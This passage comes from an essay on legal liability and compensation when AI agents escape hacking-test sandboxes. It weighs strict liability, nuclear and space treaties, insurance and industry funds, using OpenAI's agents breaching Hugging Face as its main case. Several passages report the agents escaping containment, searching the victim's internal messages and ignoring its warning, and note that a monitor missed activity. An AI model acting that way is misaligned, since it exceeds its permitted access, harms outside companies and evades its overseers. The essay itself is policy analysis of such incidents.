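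Bangladesh is also a better example for developers than the White House Accord. Within weeks of the collapse, competing clothing brands signed a binding agreement with trade unions on safety in factories whose workers the brands did not employ. More than 200 brands eventually joined. Independent engineers inspected the buildings, published their findings and set deadlines for repairs. The unions could take a brand to arbitration, and in 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle such a case.

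AI developers could sign a similar contract that includes the clause above and has an organisation such as METR inspect the sandboxes. Finding someone to fill the unions' role would be harder, because the possible victims of an escaped agent have little in common beyond using the internet. California law partly solves this by letting people enforce a contract that others made expressly for their benefit. If the developers wrote the contract that way, a company in Hugging Face's position could sue under it without having signed it.

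## Strict liability and compensation when care was taken

A contract that victims can enforce helps them only if a developer breaks it. Suppose a developer assesses the risks of a test, seals the sandbox, watches every run and stops at the first alarm, but an agent still escapes through a flaw that nobody knew about. Neither the developer nor its host state has broken a duty of care, so the company whose servers the agent damaged must pay for the repairs itself.

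Even a careful developer's AI system could easily escape and cause harm. OpenAI wrote in August that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox its agents escaped from, and in its technical report it warned other organisations not to assume that any single control is fully robust. Victims of an unavoidable escape could claim compensation under strict liability, but not under a due diligence standard.

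### Making the operator pay

The International Law Commission dealt with this gap in 2006, when it finished the half of its work that it had put off in 1992. Under its principles on the allocation of loss, each state should ensure that victims of hazardous activities on its territory get prompt and adequate compensation, including victims abroad. The state should make the operator liable without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance or other financial security. In some cases the industry should also set up a common fund. If these measures are not enough, the state should make more money available.

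The operator is whoever commands or controls the activity when the accident happens, which in July 2026 was OpenAI. Under strict liability, a foreign company in Hugging Face's position would have had to prove that OpenAI's agents caused the damage and how much it cost, but not what OpenAI's staff knew in May. The company should also have had the same access to American courts as an American victim.

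*Purposes of, and Approaches to, International Liability*, a study of liability for environmental harm, explains why "adequate" compensation can be less than the victim lost. A wrongdoer must undo all the consequences of its act as far as possible. But an operator that took every precaution has done nothing wrong, so the case for making it pay rests more on the victim's innocence than on the operator's conduct. Many treaties therefore cap what the operator owes, which also makes the risk easier to insure.

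A protocol on hazardous waste, which has never entered into force, sensibly caps a careful operator's liability but removes the cap if negligence or recklessness caused the damage. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to take care even after they had bought insurance. OpenAI would probably have lost the cap by restarting its evaluations on 7 July.

The 2006 principles are even weaker law than the 2001 articles on prevention, and are written almost entirely with "should". Like the articles, they are limited to physical consequences. They also don't aim to eliminate dangerous activities. Pemmaraju recalls that the Commission's 1996 draft aimed to facilitate those that mostly benefit society despite their adverse effects. Under this approach, a developer could keep testing as long as it paid for the damage.

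### Reactors and satellites

States have taken this approach furthest with nuclear power. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a reactor pays for an accident regardless of fault. Victims can claim only against the operator and not against, say, the firm that supplied a faulty valve, a rule lawyers call channelling. The operator must pay even if terrorists caused the accident, though not if it resulted from a war.

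In return, operators get a limit on what they owe. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes three layers of compensation under the Paris system: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together. Victims generally have ten years to claim for property damage, but many member states now allow thirty years for personal injury, since radiation can take decades to make someone ill.

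The limits can be far too low. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the operator, whose liability Japan did not cap, paid out more than ¥10 trillion (tens of billions of euros) with a great deal of help from the Japanese government. Under the Paris limits, the victims would have received a small fraction of that unless a government had volunteered the rest.

Tran doubts that channelling would work for AI, because so many companies may contribute to one product. If a small company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's model, it is hard to say which company should pay, and the small one may not be able to. This objection is serious for products but much weaker for tests, because the developer normally trains the model, chooses the task and runs the computers, and is therefore the obvious operator.

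Channelling would have simplified the claims against Anthropic. The victims could have ignored Irregular, and Anthropic could have recovered some of the money from Irregular if their contract allowed it. But Germany and Austria objected to channelling while states were drafting the Paris Convention, partly because it protects other companies from the consequences of their own negligence. A contractor has less reason to check whether a sandbox is connected to the internet if no victim can sue it.

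The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes a state that launches a satellite "absolutely liable" for damage the satellite causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if a private company owns it. If one satellite hits another in orbit, a launching state pays for the damage only if it was at fault. This distinction fits George Fletcher's argument about fairness well, since satellite operators endanger each other but a farmer doesn't endanger satellites.

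The main test of the convention came on 24 January 1978, when Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canadian and American teams spent months looking for the pieces. Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the operation and claimed C$6,041,174.70, leaving out costs such as salaries that it would have paid anyway. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

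Canada's claim was mostly for the cost of finding and removing debris, but the convention covers only death, injury, and loss of or damage to property. Canada argued that radioactive debris damaged property by making the land unfit for use. Hugging Face could make a similar argument about a server that still runs but that nobody can trust until it is rebuilt. Because the two governments settled, no tribunal decided whether Canada was right. The settlement still contrasts with Trail Smelter, where the arbitrators refused to award compensation for the American government's investigations.

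Canada received about half of what it claimed for the crash of the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, three years after the crash and under one of the strictest liability rules in international law. The Soviet Union's neighbours fared much worse after Chernobyl. The Space Liability Convention also gives governments a reason to supervise private companies, because the government must pay if a rocket falls on someone abroad. The United States, for example, requires launch companies to insure against claims or show that they could pay them. It would probably supervise OpenAI's sandboxes more closely if it owed foreign victims money whenever one failed, but the prospect of owing that money also makes it unlikely to sign such a treaty.

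### Whether a hacking test is like blasting

A victim may not need a treaty, because the common law already imposes strict liability for some dangerous activities. The doctrine began with Rylands v. Fletcher (1868). A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through old shafts into a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had to pay even though only his contractors had been careless, because anyone who brings something dangerous onto his land must keep it from escaping.

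The facts of Rylands v Fletcher look a lot like Anthropic's, including the use of contractors. But English courts now confine the rule from that case to extraordinary uses of land that damage a neighbour's property, so applying it to data on a distant server would be a stretch.

American law has a broader version for "abnormally dangerous" or "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Many courts use six factors from a 1977 restatement of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Here is how they might apply to a hacking test of a leading model with its safeguards off:

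| Factor | Does it favour strict liability? |
|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Yes, unless the test network has no route out at all |
| Harm likely to be great | Uncertain. The known damage has been limited, but an agent could reach a hospital |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Disputed |
| Activity is not common | Yes. Few organisations run such tests |
| Unsuitable place | Hardly relevant, since an agent can reach almost anywhere from any network |
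| Danger outweighs value to the community | Probably not, because developers need the tests to design safeguards |

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues for strict liability. Developers themselves say that their models are getting better at breaking into computers and that their safeguards are bound to be imperfect. If some risk remains no matter what developers do, AI resembles dynamite. Under strict liability, jurors also would not have to decide what the latest research requires of a careful developer. And because strict liability is a matter of state law, a state legislature could act without waiting for Congress.

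One advantage of strict liability is that jurors don't have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. In a negligence case, the victim has to find out what a secretive company knew and then hire experts to explain what it should have done. Hugging Face has been reluctant to bring that kind of case, but under strict liability it would need little more than its own logs and invoices. However, a strict liability case might reveal much less about what went wrong, because nobody would have to prove it.

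The case against strict liability starts with the third factor. In 1979 a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and the cleanup cost a railway company almost $1 million. The company argued that the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical should be strictly liable. In Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid (1990), Judge Richard Posner refused, reasoning that negligence law is enough when ordinary care can prevent an accident, and that the leak had probably happened through carelessness and not because the chemical was impossible to transport safely.

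On that reasoning, the July attack is a surprisingly poor argument for strict liability. Ordinary precautions would probably have stopped OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in time, and the more careless the developers were, the less evidence the attack provides that care fails to prevent harm.

Some risk probably remains even when developers take reasonable care, though nobody has measured how much. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports security experts' view that such incidents will probably continue, because nobody can predict everything an advanced model will do or every flaw it will find. A monitor can also miss things, as Anthropic's did. Courts might reasonably wait for a case in which a developer took the obvious precautions and still failed to prevent harm, but a legislature doesn't have to wait for one.

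Porcaro also admits that courts have traditionally reserved this doctrine for physical harm. It would fit the case of a patient who died because an agent shut down a hospital, but it would be much less useful to Hugging Face. A statute could solve this by making the costs of investigating an intrusion and rebuilding systems recoverable, much as the 2006 principles include the cost of reasonable response measures.

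His proposal is also too broad. It would cover using a model as well as testing one, though most uses of AI are nothing like blasting, and it might make both the company hosting the model and the user liable for the whole loss. A narrower rule could apply to any test of a model that can break into outsiders' systems, if the developer has reduced the model's safeguards.

Strict liability can easily miss these cases, as European law shows. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury, property damage and lost data without proving negligence. But it compensates individuals, not companies, and only for defective products that someone has put on the market, and OpenAI never sold the prototype.

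### A careful test that should not run

Strict liability changes who pays for harm, and it can also change which tests a developer runs. In 1980 the economist Steven Shavell pointed out that negligence law gives people a reason to take care but no reason to do a dangerous thing less often. Under negligence law, a careful driver pays nothing for the accidents that care cannot prevent, however many miles he drives.

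Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer plans a series of hacking tests worth $0.3 million to it. Even though it takes all reasonable care, the tests impose an expected loss of $0.5 million on outsiders. Under negligence law the developer owes nothing, so it runs the tests and gains $0.3 million, although the developer and outsiders together lose $0.2 million. Under strict liability it would expect to pay $0.5 million to gain $0.3 million, so it makes the right decision and cancels the tests.

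Now suppose the tests also show how to make the model safer after release, which is worth $0.4 million to the public. The total benefit rises to $0.7 million, while expected losses stay at $0.5 million.

| | Developer under negligence | Developer under strict liability | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No benefit to the public | Gains $0.3 million, runs the tests | Loses $0.2 million, cancels | Lose $0.2 million if the tests run |
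| $0.4 million benefit to the public | Gains $0.3 million, runs the tests | Loses $0.2 million, cancels | Gain $0.2 million if the tests run |

The developer's calculation has not changed, because it pays for the harm but does not collect the public's benefit. This time, strict liability therefore leads it to the wrong decision. The tests should run only if the public benefit exceeds $0.2 million.

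The best argument against holding developers strictly liable only for accidents in testing is that it would give them a reason to test less and release models they understood less well. They would have to pay for every accident in testing, but after release only for those caused by their carelessness.

One solution is to also apply strict liability to the harm that a released model does. If the $0.4 million comes from avoiding accidents that the developer would otherwise have to pay for, the developer would gain $0.2 million by running the tests. This works less well when others receive the benefit, for instance when hospitals learn from a test how to defend themselves against another developer's model. A government could pay for that benefit, or require the tests by law before release.

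None of this helps a developer decide how to test. If the developer can learn the same things by testing on a network with no outside connection, the expected loss falls and the dilemma may disappear.

### Insurance and a common fund

The example also assumed that the developer could pay for all the harm it caused. Suppose the $0.5 million in expected harm came from a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $5 billion disaster, and the developer had only $1 billion in assets. It would go bankrupt after paying $1 billion, so its expected payment would be only $0.1 million. Strict liability would then fail to stop it from running the tests to gain $0.3 million.

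Compulsory insurance can fix this, as long as the insurer covers the full $5 billion and charges accordingly. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, has called on governments to make AI companies buy nuclear-style insurance. But insurance can also make a company careless, because someone else pays for its mistakes. To counter that, the insurer has to inspect sandboxes and charge more for bad ones, which requires the kind of access METR now has at Anthropic.

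The insurance market is not ready to cover harm done by autonomous AI agents. Garlick (2026), in *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company*, collected opinions the day after OpenAI's disclosure. Ed Ventham, a London broker, said that most cyber policies already cover AI-related security incidents where businesses use language models in their systems, but that cover for increasingly autonomous AI was still developing. Philip James, a lawyer, expected insurers to cover AI that a human supervises and to be more wary of fully autonomous agents. Agents in a hacking test fall into the second group, since they are about as autonomous as AI gets. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to businesses' general liability policies.

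Victims' own cyber insurance may be more useful for now, although some policies may define a hacker in a way that excludes AI agents. An insurer that pays a victim can usually take over the victim's claim against whoever caused the loss. An insurer that had paid Hugging Face's costs might therefore sue OpenAI even if Hugging Face never wanted to.

Private insurance will not be enough to cover a catastrophe. Tran examines how other fields have paid victims across borders and identifies four features that might suit AI: strict liability, channelling, compensation funds and international pooling of risk. These would work in layers, much as they do in the nuclear conventions. The paper "does not propose a specific institutional design", so it leaves open who would contribute, how much, and who would decide claims.

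Tran cites as one precedent the scheme that the World Health Organization and its partners set up for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines. Victims in poorer countries could claim compensation without proving fault or suing a foreign manufacturer. A similar scheme for AI would suit a Kenyan hospital much better than a lawsuit in San Francisco. But people accepted public backing for vaccines because vaccines protect everyone. Tran recognises that if governments backed AI companies in the same way, taxpayers would bear the losses while the companies kept the profits.

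That objection is to who funds the compensation scheme, not to having one. Oil companies pay into international funds that compensate victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance runs out. Each company contributes according to how much oil it receives by sea. AI developers could contribute according to how much computing power they use for dangerous tests. The main oil fund can also pay when nobody can identify the tanker. A similar rule for AI would help a company that finds an AI agent in its network and cannot tell whose it is.

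American reactor owners have another arrangement that AI developers could copy. Each owner buys about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the owners share the excess, up to about $160 million per reactor. This gives every owner a strong reason, which AI developers currently lack, to care about the others' safety.

The international part is the least likely to happen. Governments would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and cautious countries might refuse to pay for reckless ones. Tran thinks rivalry between the United States and China makes an agreement even harder, and notes that neither nuclear convention covers China's reactors. A fund among the leading American developers would be much easier to set up. If it paid foreign victims too, it would cover a large share of the risk without a treaty.

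### What Hugging Face asked for

With no fund and no lawsuit, Hugging Face had to rely on asking OpenAI for help. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, made two public requests on 25 July after meeting OpenAI's executives, ITPro reported. He asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces, the records of what they did, and to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that the Hugging Face community could build cyber defences.

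*Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by saying a technical report was coming and outside advisers were taking part in the review. OpenAI did not publicly agree to either request. On 31 July, Delangue told CNN that the two companies were having "good conversations", Novak reported. OpenAI's August account mentions neither the computing power nor any payment to Hugging Face, and the companies do not appear to have agreed on either request by early December.

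The request for traces is easier to justify, because only the developer has the full record. Ticong points out that OpenAI could remove passwords and details of unrepaired flaws before publishing. OpenAI went part of the way by giving METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, as Forlini reported, and by quoting some of the agents' messages in its shorter account.

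Outside researchers have provided more details. In Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, they published a dataset in September, compiled from evidence the agents left in public. They found that agents had searched Hugging Face's internal messages for information about the test and had ignored a warning from the company. It is odd for a victim to have to rely on volunteers for these details when the developer has the logs.

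The $100 million is harder to defend as compensation. Hugging Face has not published what the attack cost it, but the direct costs of rebuilding and investigating were probably much lower than that. For comparison, OpenAI used 3 million hours of processor time on its own investigation, and experts told Forlini that this was worth between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI spent that on understanding its own failure, and none of it went to repairs for the victims.

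The request looks more like restoration in environmental law. When a polluter can't restore what it destroyed, the Commission thought it reasonable to introduce something equivalent. Money for shared cyber defences would similarly help everyone agents might attack next. But Hugging Face was able to rebuild its servers, and Delangue was not a disinterested spokesman for the public, because the computing power would also benefit Hugging Face's business.

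The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* argues that what OpenAI owes depends on how the agents got out. If they escaped on their own, the whole industry has a new problem and a fund makes sense. If an engineer misconfigured the sandbox, OpenAI made one mistake and owes an apology. But for Hugging Face's own losses, a careless mistake would strengthen the case for compensation, because negligence law makes companies pay for harm caused by carelessness. Under strict liability, the cause of the escape would hardly matter. The argument better explains why one company's mistake would not justify a $100 million fund for everybody.

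OpenAI has since offered a much larger sum to other people. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on 3 September, it committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber defence tools, along with training and technical support. It hopes recipients will use the access within six months. Those with priority include water companies, power grids, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers.

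OpenAI did not present the programme as repair for what happened in July, and the announcement does not mention Hugging Face. The programme also costs OpenAI less than the list price of the access, because OpenAI is giving away its own product. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI sells computing at a 70% margin. If that margin applied here, $1 billion of access at list prices would cost OpenAI about $300 million, and the $100 million that Delangue wanted would cost about $30 million. The programme could do a lot of good, but OpenAI decides who gets help, and its criteria do not include having been hacked by its agents.
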